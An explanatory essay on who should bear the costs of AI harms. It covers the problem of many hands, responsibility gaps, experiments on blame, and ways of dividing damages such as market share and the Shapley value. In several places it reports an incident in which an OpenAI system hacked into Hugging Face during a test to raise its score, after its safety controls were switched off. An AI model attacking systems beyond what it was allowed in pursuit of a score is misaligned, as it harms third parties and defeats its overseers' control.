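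Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe what they think institutions should do. Their essay, which announces a non-profit research organisation called STABL, charts attitudes to AI by how seriously people take two things: AI's potential to transform society, and the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. Technological determinists expect superintelligence to remove those obstacles. Defenders of the status quo treat existing organisations and professions as fixed and insist that technology fit around them. The "missing quadrant" contains people who take both seriously, and Kapoor and colleagues think there are too few of them.

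Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease quickly, and others reply that AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials, but they also want to know whether computer simulations could make testing faster and how regulators could change to allow it. They see institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform.

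Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore favour many kinds of defence, of which making the models safe is only one. They say the most neglected is resilience, broadly society's ability to withstand shocks and recover. If people and organisations set the pace of change, as they argue, then employers and governments control much of what happens to workers, and a policy aimed only at providers would miss much of this.

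But resilience costs money. Patients may pay when a hospital buys extra security against stray AI agents, and taxpayers may pay when a government retrains clerks, even though AI companies helped to create these problems. A public institution can organise the response without paying for all of it.

Governments may also fail to act. In a September newsletter post, *AI*, Parekh (2026) wrote that governments had so far responded "mostly by debating, drafting and waiting". The EU's enforcement powers and the laws in California and New York are exceptions, but they do little about lost jobs or loneliness. Until legislatures provide money, assigning these costs to governments leaves the victims to bear them.

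### Small firms and open-weight models

Heavy duties can also protect the largest companies from competition. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, warns that if the makers of general-purpose tools were liable, only big businesses with good lawyers would be able to create them (quoted in Willison, 2024). Howard would regulate high-risk uses instead, such as those in healthcare and criminal justice.

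Some compliance costs burden small companies more because they do not depend much on a company's size. If testing and legal advice cost $2 million a year, a company with $5 million in revenue would spend 40% of it on them, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.004%.

Ball points out that developers of *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, often can't monitor how people use the models, and that other people can remove the safeguards, frequently with very little computing power. A duty to detect misuse or recall a dangerous model could therefore amount to a ban on open release. In 2025, Ball thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks, but accepted that this could change.

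Exempting smaller developers would help, if the law defines them well. Ball warns that a threshold based on a model's characteristics will catch smaller and smaller firms as the technology advances, and would rather regulate each leading company as a whole. California's law already uses a $500 million revenue threshold to exempt smaller firms from its main duties. Raman and colleagues also want to limit which models and systems the rules cover, to avoid overburdening companies with few resources.

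Revenue is a poor guide to harm, though. A small laboratory can give a model to millions of people and earn nothing from it. A complete exemption for open-weight models would also reward companies for giving up control of their products. It seems fairer to judge the developer on the decision to release the model, including what it had tested and knew at the time. A business that later builds the model into its own chatbot can monitor that chatbot, and should take on the duties the original developer can no longer perform.

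### Who is the better bearer of each cost

Users are better placed to bear a cost when they understand the risk, accept it freely and can easily avoid it, and when nobody else is hurt. An adult who knows that chatbots make mistakes can reasonably bear the loss when a chatbot's recipe turns out badly. Children often don't meet these conditions, and nobody meets them for slow effects that no single user could detect.

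Deployers should bear the costs of their own choices, such as a bank's decision to replace its support staff, as long as they had the information to choose well. But if the developer concealed a fault in the model, or no deployer could reasonably have found it, the developer should pay for the harm the fault causes.

When AI causes losses by changing wages or prices, governments are usually the best source of help, especially if many causes contributed and nobody was careless. They can support a clerk who lost a job without working out which chatbot replaced them, and taxes can spread the expense among the customers and shareholders who gained. A legislature may still decide to raise the money by having AI companies contribute more than other taxpayers, but the government can help the clerk before that is decided.

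Providers are better placed to bear the costs when a harm comes from the model itself or from a design that only they can change, and when they knew about the harm or could easily have discovered it.

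## What makes responsibility hard to assign when many actors contribute?

A company that controlled a model, or knew about its dangers, is a good candidate to pay for the harm it does. But when many companies contribute to a harm, it can be hard to tell which of them had that control or knowledge, or whether any of them did. This is the problem of many hands, and it combines four difficulties that people often treat as one:

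- Nobody may be able to trace the cause. Suppose a university's exam-monitoring software wrongly accuses a student of leaving the room. The fault could lie in the university's settings, the software firm's code, or a face-recognition service that the firm rents from a third company.
- Nobody may have foreseen the result. When OpenAI's system hacked into Hugging Face during a test, it was trying to get a better score, and nobody had told it to attack another company.
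- Each contribution may seem too small to matter. One fake product review written by AI barely changes how much anyone trusts reviews, but millions of them might.
- No one may have been able to prevent the harm alone. If a call centre closes because most of its clients have switched to chatbots, any one of those clients could have stayed and the clerks would still have lost their jobs.

Good evidence might reveal the fault in the exam software, but even with such evidence, no single client could have saved the call centre.

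### From government offices to machine learning

The political theorist Dennis Thompson, who named this problem, observed in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and acted willingly and knowingly.

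Even when many actors contribute to a harm, it is often possible to identify individuals who are responsible. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that joint action leaves nobody responsible. In related work, they distinguish a responsibility *void*, where no individual is responsible for the outcome, from *fragmented* responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that a stolen card is blocked when it isn't, and the thief empties the account. The developer may be responsible for the false answer and the bank for failing to check that the card was blocked, which would make responsibility fragmented rather than absent.

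In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to computers and described four barriers to accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper that Nissenbaum co-wrote, summarise them:

- *Many hands*: separate teams write parts of a program, which also depends on other companies' software and on the hardware that runs it.
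- *Bugs*: developers treat errors as an unavoidable natural hazard of programming, so nobody has to answer for them.
- *The computer as scapegoat*: people blame the machine and stop looking for a responsible human. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting.
- *Ownership without liability*: companies own and sell software but disclaim responsibility for it in their terms of service.

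Only the first barrier depends on the number of contributors. A company that built a product alone could still call its mistakes bugs or point to its terms of service.

Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning raises these barriers. Several groups may shape a single model. One chooses the data and defines the task, another picks a type of model, and others train many versions and keep the one that scores best. A bias in the data can grow when developers choose among the versions. Many firms also start with a model that another company has trained, and many people contributed to that model too.

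The statistical nature of machine learning also makes it easier to use "bugs" as an excuse. Suppose a model for detecting skin cancer is right 94% of the time in tests. If it does as well in clinics, its developers can say they expected each of its mistakes. If it does much worse, they may call the decline a bug even when negligence caused it.

Cooper and colleagues describe tracing harm from reused models as "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier". They also raise a question that tracing would not answer. If a model makes more mistakes about one group of people, everyone in the group faces a higher risk, but only some are harmed. It is unclear whether the company should answer to the whole group or only to those who are harmed.

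### How supply chains disperse responsibility

Companies often rent AI instead of building it. They send data over the internet to a model on another company's computers and receive an answer. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) points out that this differs from buying a component and installing it, because each supplier keeps control of its own part while the product is in use. The exam-monitoring example above is partly real, since the paper mentions software for universities that repackages Amazon's facial recognition. The same cloud company can also appear several times in one chain, supplying a model to one firm and computing power to another.

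Each firm may understand only the nearest part of its chain. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the *accountability horizon*. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that companies withhold what they know about risks mostly to protect commercial secrets. A company may also not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may appear only when its technology interacts with someone else's.

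Some of the difficulty is mathematical. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that an AI system can give the same output for different inputs, so it is not always possible to trace an output to a unique source. Similarly, a $12 restaurant bill for two dishes could mean that they cost $5 and $7 or $6 each. One system's outputs can also become another's training data, which makes the original source even harder to find.

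Cobbe and colleagues argue that dispersed responsibility is partly deliberate, because providers structure supply chains to keep control and commercial advantage while minimising their legal risk and accountability. A provider that rents out a model keeps it on its own computers but typically does little to check who its customers are or what they intend to do. Smaller customers usually have to accept a standard contract.

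These practices are consistent with the claim but don't prove it. Cost could also explain them, since checking every customer would be expensive and a standard contract is cheaper than negotiating thousands. Hopkins and colleagues describe a less deliberate process, in which supply chains grew through many competitive transactions with little shared planning. They think this led people to assume that nobody had much responsibility, which benefited the most powerful companies.

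Both accounts could be true of different firms, and there is little evidence to choose between them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have done relatively little to document the relationships between organisations in these chains. Contracts and internal documents would reveal more about motives, but a legislature does not need to know why a chain is organised as it is. A provider that keeps the power to change a model should keep the responsibility that goes with that power, whatever the terms of its contract.

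A reviewer on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, interprets work by Cobbe and colleagues as showing that there is often no single entity that people can legitimately hold accountable. Cobbe and colleagues are slightly more cautious, saying that one organisation may still be the right one to hold to account but that identifying it has become much harder.

### When nobody foresaw the result

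Even when a harm can be traced to its cause, it may be one that nobody foresaw. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that this would become normal as machines learned from experience. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine answers for what it does. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict its future behaviour, so Matthias concluded that it would be wrong to hold them morally responsible or liable. Society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine causes harm and no human seems to meet the conditions for blame.

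The argument is strongest when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm, and weaker when only the details were unpredictable. The owner of an aggressive dog cannot know which visitor it will bite, but can expect it to bite somebody.

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) denies that technology creates such a gap. Tigard disagrees both with pessimists who would restrict or ban AI because of the gap and with optimists who hope to bridge it. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. For example, people can ask someone to explain a decision even when blame would be unfair. That is a good reason to expect explanations from AI companies, but Matthias could accept it and still say that sometimes nobody is to blame.

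Kiener (2025) argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. This fits the stolen-card example better than Matthias's gap does, since both the developer and the bank could have acted differently. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that gaps are sometimes welcome, because some decisions involve a moral loss whatever people choose, and a machine can relieve them of part of the burden. That might comfort a doctor who has to decide which patient to treat first, but it is a poor reason to relieve a company of the cost of harm it profits from.

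### Tracing harm back to human intentions

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026), a more recent reply to Matthias, points out that a person has to choose every machine-learning system's *objective function*, a mathematical statement of what training should achieve. In a language model, the objective might be to predict the next word. Developers then choose the data and further training, deployers choose the setting and safeguards, and users write the prompts. After release, operators and users also have a duty to watch for harm and respond to it. Hilbert concludes that human intentions are present throughout the process, even if nobody intended a particular output.

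He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker of an ordinary die chooses to give it six sides but doesn't choose which number comes up. The maker can calculate that a particular number will come up five times in a row about 0.01% of the time. If that result would hurt someone, the maker should redesign the die or warn people. Similarly, an AI company doesn't choose each sentence its chatbot produces, but its decisions make some kinds of sentence more likely.

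A company can foresee a pattern without foreseeing individual cases. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania, which Hilbert calculates to be 630,000 of its 900 million weekly users. This does not mean that ChatGPT made them ill, since many may have been ill already. But OpenAI can hardly say that it did not expect people in a mental-health crisis to use its product.

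Hilbert would ask whether the relevant intention was each party's own, whether its choices caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of responsibility it should bear. He concedes that it remains hard to divide responsibility among many firms, prove fault inside a model that outsiders cannot understand, handle harm that appears only after release, and provide remedies quickly enough.

The approach works well against the claim that "the AI did it". In the Hugging Face break-in, Hilbert writes, an operator had switched off safety controls and given the system the sole aim of scoring well on a security test. People made both choices. But intending to get a high test score is different from intending to hack another company, so how much blame is fair depends mostly on whether they should have foreseen the attack.

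Hilbert's method is less useful for harm that many systems produce together. Someone chose an objective for each trading program in the flash crash, but nobody chose one for the market as a whole. An investigator could trace every program back to its makers and find a series of reasonable decisions. Critch and Russell call this kind of case diffusion of responsibility.

### Whom people blame

Some philosophers worry that people will blame machines and let companies escape. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) tested how people distribute blame in three online experiments with a total of 1,153 US residents. Participants read a short story about an AI system that made a decision about a person, then rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and its deployer deserved. The paper calls the deployer the "user".

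In the first experiment, 209 people read that a company's AI system had rejected Taylor for a job. Depending on the version, the system gave no explanation, said Taylor lacked experience, or said it had rejected her because she was a woman. Citing her lack of experience did not affect blame. The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the deployer, but not for the AI system.

In the second experiment, 406 people rated blame in a case where a hospital's AI system classified a patient, Taylor, as non-critical despite symptoms of a heart attack. After an eight-hour wait, she either received medication or had a heart attack and died. The researchers measured effects with partial eta squared, which compares the variation in ratings due to one factor with the variation that remains unexplained. The system's explanation affected blame for the developer (0.06) more than blame for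 the hospital (0.02). Whether Taylor died affected blame for the hospital (0.07) more than blame for the developer (0.02).

A third experiment, with 538 people, included racial discrimination and kidney failure and produced a similar pattern. The researchers also told some participants that the AI system had learned its rules without its developer setting them explicitly, which is close to the situation that worried Matthias. This information barely changed how autonomous people thought the system was, so the experiment could not show whether greater autonomy shifts blame.

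Participants whose written reasons emphasised the machine's role gave it about 1.8 points more blame than others did, after the researchers allowed for their other reasons and the details of the story. They also gave the developer about 0.3 points more blame and rated the deployer about the same as others did, so in these stories blaming the machine more did not go with blaming the humans less.

Participants rated each party separately, so they could give all three the maximum. The results show that people readily blame several parties at once, which is closer to Kiener's abundance of responsibility than to Matthias's gap. They don't show how people would divide a fixed total among the parties. Each story also had one developer, one deployer and one victim, and people might react differently to a slight rise in loneliness with no named victim. Even consistent public opinion about blame would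 not establish who deserves it.

### When each contribution is tiny

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit uses an example to explain why small effects can matter. A thousand torturers each press a button that very slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference that one torturer makes, but together the torturers cause agony. If imperceptible effects don't count, none of the torturers does anything wrong, which is absurd.

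Parfit concluded in 1984 that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm (*The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, 2004). His example involved imaginary torturers, but Shrader-Frechette, in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (1987), raised the same issue about the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, which killed and injured some people and may have harmed many others slightly and painlessly.

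Parfit later changed his mind about the explanation. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he argued that people never need to appeal to what a group does together, because the effects of each act are enough. Each torturer adds a tiny amount of pain to each of a thousand people, and the total is significant even if none of those people notices their own share.

Suppose a change in a chatbot's design causes each of ten million users to spend one minute less a week with friends. Few of them would notice, but together they would lose about 19 years of time with friends every week. A large provider can therefore seldom claim that its contribution was small, even when each user's loss is. A person who posts one fake review can make that claim more credibly, though many people may still read the review.

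A contributor's responsibility also doesn't depend on whether the other causes are human. Parfit imagines a torturer's nephew who presses the button on a holiday, when lightning has already half-charged the machines. His act does as much harm as it would if other torturers had charged them. Likewise, a company whose chatbot makes people lonelier can't excuse its contribution by pointing out that working from home also makes them lonely.

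The main reply is that there is no reason to avoid a contribution that truly makes no difference. Parfit accepts this, and describes a cart that carries water to thirsty men in the desert. While there is room, each person who adds a pint gives every man a little more to drink. Once the cart is full, another pint only makes it overflow, so there is no reason to add one. By the same reasoning, if people have already stopped believing any online reviews, one more fake review does no further damage to their trust.

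The difference between a tiny effect and no effect matters, but people often cannot tell in advance which they will have. Parfit proposes multiplying the size of each possible effect by its probability. Suppose a call centre's closure would cost 1,000 clerks $3,000 each, or $3 million in total. If a client thinks there is a 1% chance that its departure will close the centre, the expected loss is $30,000. The client has a reason to consider that loss even though its departure will probably change nothing.

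### When no one could have prevented the harm alone

Sometimes a contributor can be almost certain that the harm will happen anyway. When all three large clients left a call centre that would have closed if any two had left, each departure was a cause under the NESS test. Parfit's draft suggests a different conclusion about harm. He imagines two men who shoot him at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. He argues that neither man harms him in the sense that matters morally, because he would have died without that man's shot. The men harm him only as a pair, and the three clients likewise harmed the clerks only as a group.

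Parfit still finds fault with both gunmen. If each meant to kill him and did not know about the other, Parfit thinks each deserves as much blame as a successful murderer, because blame should not depend on luck. If they had agreed to shoot together, each acted wrongly when he agreed, since his agreement made the other man more likely to shoot.

People are harder to judge when they have no agreement and no wish to do harm but know that others will act anyway. Parfit argues that they should hold back if they lose nothing by it, in case enough others do the same. If they do lose something and nobody else holds back, the result is slightly worse than if they had acted. For example, an AI company that refuses to sell customer-service software to banks may lose revenue without saving any clerk's job, because the banks buy from its competitors.

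A company has a fair excuse for not acting alone if a competitor really would take its place. This excuse is weaker for the few companies that can train the most capable models. It also doesn't excuse a company that opposes a rule binding all its competitors, because its opposition may defeat the rule. A company in this position has a duty much like the one Young describes, to help change the system that produces the harm.

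### What better records could settle

Records help most with tracing. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes a proposal, *reviewability*, for organisations to record relevant information throughout a system's life, starting with the problem they want it to solve and how it will affect people. Suppliers would also need to record which models and data they passed on, and when they changed them. With these records, an investigator could probably find out whether the university, the software firm or the face-recognition company was at fault in the exam example.

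Hilbert reports that investigators of the Hugging Face break-in recovered roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of more than 160 an hour. But Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that monitoring may not work well when agents act at such speed and scale and people cannot interpret their decisions. Even a complete list of an agent's actions may not explain why it took them.

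Someone also has to decide in advance what to record. *Accountability Capture* (2025) notes that this probably requires a detailed understanding of how a system works and how people built and use it. In a long supply chain, perhaps no single firm has that understanding. One company's records would also miss interactions like those in the flash crash, unless someone combined them with other companies' records.

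Records can partly resolve disputes about foresight. Internal test results and complaints could show that a company knew about a danger it claims it did not foresee. But if nobody could reasonably have expected the harm, complete records would only confirm that.

Records would help less with the problem of tiny contributions. They could show how many people a product affected and by how much, which would make it harder to dismiss a large total as a series of trivial losses. But people would still have to decide whether such small losses should count, and whether someone who added very little to them did anything wrong.

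If a company could not have prevented a harm alone, better records would not change that, and they might even strengthen its defence. If the call centre had kept full records of its contracts, each client could use them to prove that the centre would have closed even if that client had stayed.

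## Can a harm with many causes be divided among those who contributed?

When several companies have helped to cause a harm, someone has to decide how much each of them owes. Lawyers call this *apportionment*. Courts and economists have several ways of doing it, which can produce very different shares on the same facts.

In an invented case, firms A, B and C sell similar AI systems. Customers use A's system for 50 units, B's for 30 and C's for 20, where a unit might be a million hours. Combined use causes $100 million of harm if it reaches 60 units, and none below that. Combined use is 100 units, so the harm happens.

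### Who made the difference?

Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, which is called the *but-for test*. Without A, combined use would have been 50 units and nobody would have been harmed. Without B it would have been 70, and without C 80, so the harm would still have happened because both totals are above 60. A is therefore the only but-for cause and could owe the whole $100 million, even though A's 50 units would have been harmless alone.

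A strict but-for test can excuse everyone who contributed to a harm. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses two campers who carelessly leave their fires burning. The fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge, which either fire could have destroyed alone. Each camper can truthfully say that the lodge would have burned down anyway, so the test excuses them both.

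The same thing can happen in the three-firm case. Suppose A sells half its business to an unconnected company, so that four firms supply 25, 25, 30 and 20 units. Removing any one leaves at least 70 units, so none is a but-for cause, even though total use and the harm are unchanged. The test is therefore least useful in industries with many suppliers.

The NESS test avoids this problem. In the original case, it counts B and C as causes too, because A needs one of them to reach 60 units. However, the test does not determine each contributor's share of the harm.

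### When one contributor cannot pay

Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect all the damages from any one liable party. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a victim who has lost $100,000. A jury finds the victim 1% at fault, a wealthy defendant 1% and a poorer defendant 98%. The victim can collect $99,000 from the wealthy defendant. Under *proportionate liability*, where each defendant owes only its own share, the wealthy defendant would owe $1,000.

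A defendant who has paid the full damages can usually recover the other contributors' shares from them. Joint and several liability therefore determines who bears the loss if a contributor is bankrupt or out of reach, not how the harm is divided. If a court held all three AI firms liable in this way and A and B then failed, C would owe the full $100 million even though it supplied only a fifth of the use.

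Proportionate liability leaves that risk with the victim, and AI may make the problem worse. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in accidents involving generative AI, and 36% of them put some of the blame on the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked for a new division of blame. In between 27% and 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the calculation, the juror moved some of its share to the victim or to the person who had used the AI. Any share moved to the victim usually reduces the victim's compensation. The researchers suggest a narrow use of joint and several liability against those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care.

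Colorado has moved the other way. *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, from the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, says the state's original AI law imposed joint and several liability, while its 2026 replacement uses comparative fault. The new rule covers lawsuits over unlawful discrimination, such as when software influences who gets a job. Fault depends on what the developer and the deployer each did wrong, and according to Finnegan, another law firm, the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system for its intended purpose. According to Davis Polk, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the state's Attorney General has finished the necessary rules by then.

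### Dividing by market share

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a Supreme Court of California case, concerned DES, a drug doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Judith Sindell's mother took it during pregnancy. Sindell later developed a tumour and sued several manufacturers. About 200 companies had made the drug, and so many years had passed that she could not find out whose pills her mother had taken.

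California already had a rule for a simpler version of this problem. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a shot hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell which hunter had fired it, so the court held both liable unless one could prove the shot wasn't his. Both possible culprits were in court in that case, but Sindell's appeal involved only five of about 200 manufacturers, and perhaps none of the five had made the pills.

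The court voted four to three to let Sindell's case go ahead under a new rule, *market-share liability*. If she sued companies that together had a "substantial" share of the relevant market, each would owe a fraction of her damages equal to its own market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. Suppose 1,000 women each lost $1 million, and one manufacturer had sold 30% of the drug. It probably caused about 300 of the injuries, or $300 million of harm. If it pays 30% of each claim, it pays $300 million in total, although some of that goes to women it never hurt.

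Several facts made this workable. Every manufacturer used the same formula, so one company's pill was presumably as dangerous as another's. Sindell said that Eli Lilly and five or six other firms had made 90% of the supply, so a case against a few companies could cover most of the market. A company could also clear itself, as one did by proving that it hadn't made DES until after Sindell was born.

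Justice Richardson objected in his dissent that a company might have to pay a woman whom it had almost certainly not harmed. He also thought that companies within reach of California's courts would be paying for those outside it, and complained that the majority had not defined "substantial". The last complaint was fair, since the Supreme Court of California had to consider in a later case whether a manufacturer with 10% of national sales met the standard.

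Dividing the harm by market share would charge the three AI firms $50 million, $30 million and $20 million. But the reasoning behind *Sindell* does not apply to them. In *Sindell*, each woman's injury came from one company's pills, and market share was an estimate of how many injuries each company had caused. In the three-firm case there is nothing to estimate, because everyone knows what each firm did and the harm came from their combined actions, so dividing by market share would charge firms for how much they sold.

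### Degrees of responsibility

Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close each contributor came to being decisive. A contributor's *degree of responsibility* is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that contributor alone. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive. Each voter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the winner's six voters has a degree of 1.

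A's use is already decisive, so k is 0 and A's degree is 1. B's use is not decisive, but it would be if C had supplied nothing, because A and B together would reach 80, while A alone would reach only 50. One change is enough, so k is 1 and B's degree is 1/2. C's degree is also 1/2, by the same reasoning with B removed.

These degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares of the harm. A court that multiplied each by $100 million would collect $200 million for a $100 million harm. It could halve the amounts to $50 million, $25 million and $25 million, but Chockler and Halpern did not design the measure for dividing damages. They also suggest a version that gives larger contributors more weight. Here, it leaves A at 1 and gives B 0.6 and C 0.4, so the total is still 2.

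According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Gerstenberg and Lagnado found in experiments that the measure was better than a simple but-for model at predicting how people assign responsibility within a group.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The man with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each has a *degree of blame* of 1/10, because that was his chance of being the killer given what he knew. A court might instead judge blame by what a party should have known. If A had no way of learning about the 60-unit threshold, its blame could be close to zero while its responsibility was still 1.

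### The Shapley value

In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a method that does produce shares. For each order in which the firms could enter the market one at a time, the method assigns the whole harm to the firm whose arrival brings combined use to 60. A firm's share is the average of the harm assigned to it across all the orders.

| Order of entry | Combined use after each entry | Firm that triggers the harm |
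|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 80, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 70, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 30, 80, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 30, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 20, 70, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 20, 50, 100 | A |

A triggers the harm in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each. A's *Shapley value* is therefore four-sixths of $100 million, or about $66.7 million, and B and C owe about $16.7 million each. The orders are hypothetical, and the result does not depend on who actually entered first.

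The shares always add up to the total, a party that never makes a difference owes nothing, and parties that always make the same difference owe the same. Dehez and Ferey (2013) argue in *How to Share Joint Liability* that the method's principles match those of tort law. The calculation gets harder as the number of parties grows, since ten firms can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) offers a shortcut for networks in which one party's losses spread to others.

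### Why the choice of method is not technical

For the same three firms and the same harm, the methods give these results:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | up to $100 million | nothing | nothing |
| Market share | $50 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| Degree of responsibility (not a share) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | $66.7 million | $16.7 million | $16.7 million |
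| Equal shares | $33.3 million | $33.3 million | $33.3 million |

The last row follows a presumption in the Principles of European Tort Law, which Ferey and Dehez quote. The presumption applies when several parties probably contributed but none of them caused the whole harm or any part that a court can identify.

All of these answers are arithmetically correct. Someone who thinks firms should pay in proportion to what they gained will probably prefer market share, because revenue tends to follow use. Someone who cares more about the power to prevent harm will want A to pay most. C might complain that it pays as much as B under the Shapley value, even though B supplied 50% more. B could reply that its 30 units and C's 20 made the same difference, since either was enough when added to A's 50 and neither was enough without them.

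Economists such as Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers*, study the incentives each rule creates. A firm that pays only a share of the harm may take too little care. A would not spend $80 million to prevent the $100 million harm if its Shapley bill were only $66.7 million. Billing A for the full amount would solve that problem, but it would leave B and C with no reason to be careful, even though they could have prevented the harm by acting together.

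The Shapley value also has a weakness, because splitting a company can change how much each firm owes. After A sells half its business, any three of the four firms can cause the harm and no two can, so each owes a quarter, or $25 million. The two halves of A's old business now owe $50 million between them instead of $66.7 million, and B and C make up the difference. A court would have to decide whether two companies under common ownership count as one.

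The position of the threshold also matters. If the harm began at 85 units, all three firms would be necessary and each would owe a third under the Shapley value, including C with its 20 units. If there were no threshold and each unit of use added $1 million of harm, the but-for test, market share and the Shapley value would all give $50 million, $30 million and $20 million. Choosing a method is therefore much easier when harm grows steadily with use.

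### Heat damage and the oil companies

Climate change is close to that easy case. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) estimates how much each of 111 fossil-fuel producers contributed to the economic damage from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020. This is the closest working precedent for dividing a diffuse harm among companies.

To estimate how much each fossil fuel company contributed to global warming, researchers began with a public database of the companies' emissions, including the carbon dioxide that customers release when they burn the fuel. They then used a simplified climate model to simulate global temperature more than 1,000 times with all the world's emissions, and again with one company's emissions removed. The difference in temperature is that company's contribution, so the comparison works as a but-for test. Chevron's emissions,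 for example, account for about 0.025 °C of the more than 1 °C of warming by 2020.

Next, Callahan and Mankin used 80 simulations from more detailed climate models to translate global warming into the temperature of the five hottest days of the year in each region. They then used a statistical relationship to link the temperature of those days to economic growth. Tropical regions lose more than one percentage point of growth for each extra degree on those days, while temperate regions are much less affected. They repeated the loss calculation 10,000 times to see how the uncertainties combined.

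They estimate that the world economy would be $28 trillion richer without the extreme heat caused by the 111 companies' emissions, with a 90% range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Chevron's share of that loss is $1.98 trillion, with a range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion. Those ranges are wide, but even the 99% ranges for the five largest emitters exclude zero. The effect of a single heatwave is harder to estimate. For the 2010 heatwave in Russia, Chevron's estimated effect runs from a gain of $0.99 billion to a loss of $7.69 billion.

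Total climate losses rise almost in a straight line with emissions. Each percentage point of the world's emissions since 1850 adds about $834 billion, so the main methods of division should give similar shares. The starting date makes a bigger difference. A company with 5% of emissions is responsible for $4.2 trillion if the count begins in 1850. The figure is $3.3 trillion if it begins in 1977, when ExxonMobil first accurately projected warming, and $2.5 trillion if it begins in 1990, around the time a scientific consensus formed. Climate models can't determine which date to use, because the choice depends on whether a company should pay for harm it could not have known about.

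Everett and Tomb (2025), in *The Faux Science of Outlawing Fossil Fuels*, object that Callahan and Mankin accept without evidence that industrial emissions cause catastrophic warming, and call Callahan and Mankin's paper a blueprint for lawsuits. That paper is openly meant to help courts, but the objection about evidence is weak because the paper uses climate methods that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also relies on. The paper is limited to heat, however, and Catanoso, in *Study in Nature lays out new pathway to assess climate liability*, points out that hurricanes and floods would need much more complex assessments.

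The calculation has more serious problems. It removes Chevron's emissions but assumes that the rest of the oil trade stays the same. If other producers would have sold more oil in Chevron's absence, the world would have been nearly as hot. It also attributes emissions to the producer when somebody else burned the fuel. One could attribute the same tonne of carbon dioxide to the oil company, the airline that bought the fuel or the passengers, and the climate model would work equally well for any of them. Callahan and Mankin also leave out the benefits of fossil fuels, which they acknowledge have been immense.

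Courts have not yet awarded damages based on such estimates. Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors' Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) reported that only a small fraction of climate lawsuits worldwide had succeeded, and that none of those had led to liability damages.

### What the same calculation would need for AI

An equivalent estimate for AI would need records of how much people used each company's systems, and for what. It would also need a measured effect of that use, a *baseline* (an estimate of what would have happened without AI), and a common unit for comparing the companies' contributions.

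Harm from carbon dioxide is easier to divide. Production records go back more than a century, and a tonne of the gas has the same effect on the climate whichever company's fuel it came from and whatever year it was emitted. *Sindell* depended on a similar fact, because every manufacturer's pills had the same formula. But an hour with an AI companion that encourages a teenager to ring a friend may have the opposite effect from an hour with one that discourages it, and an update can change either product overnight.

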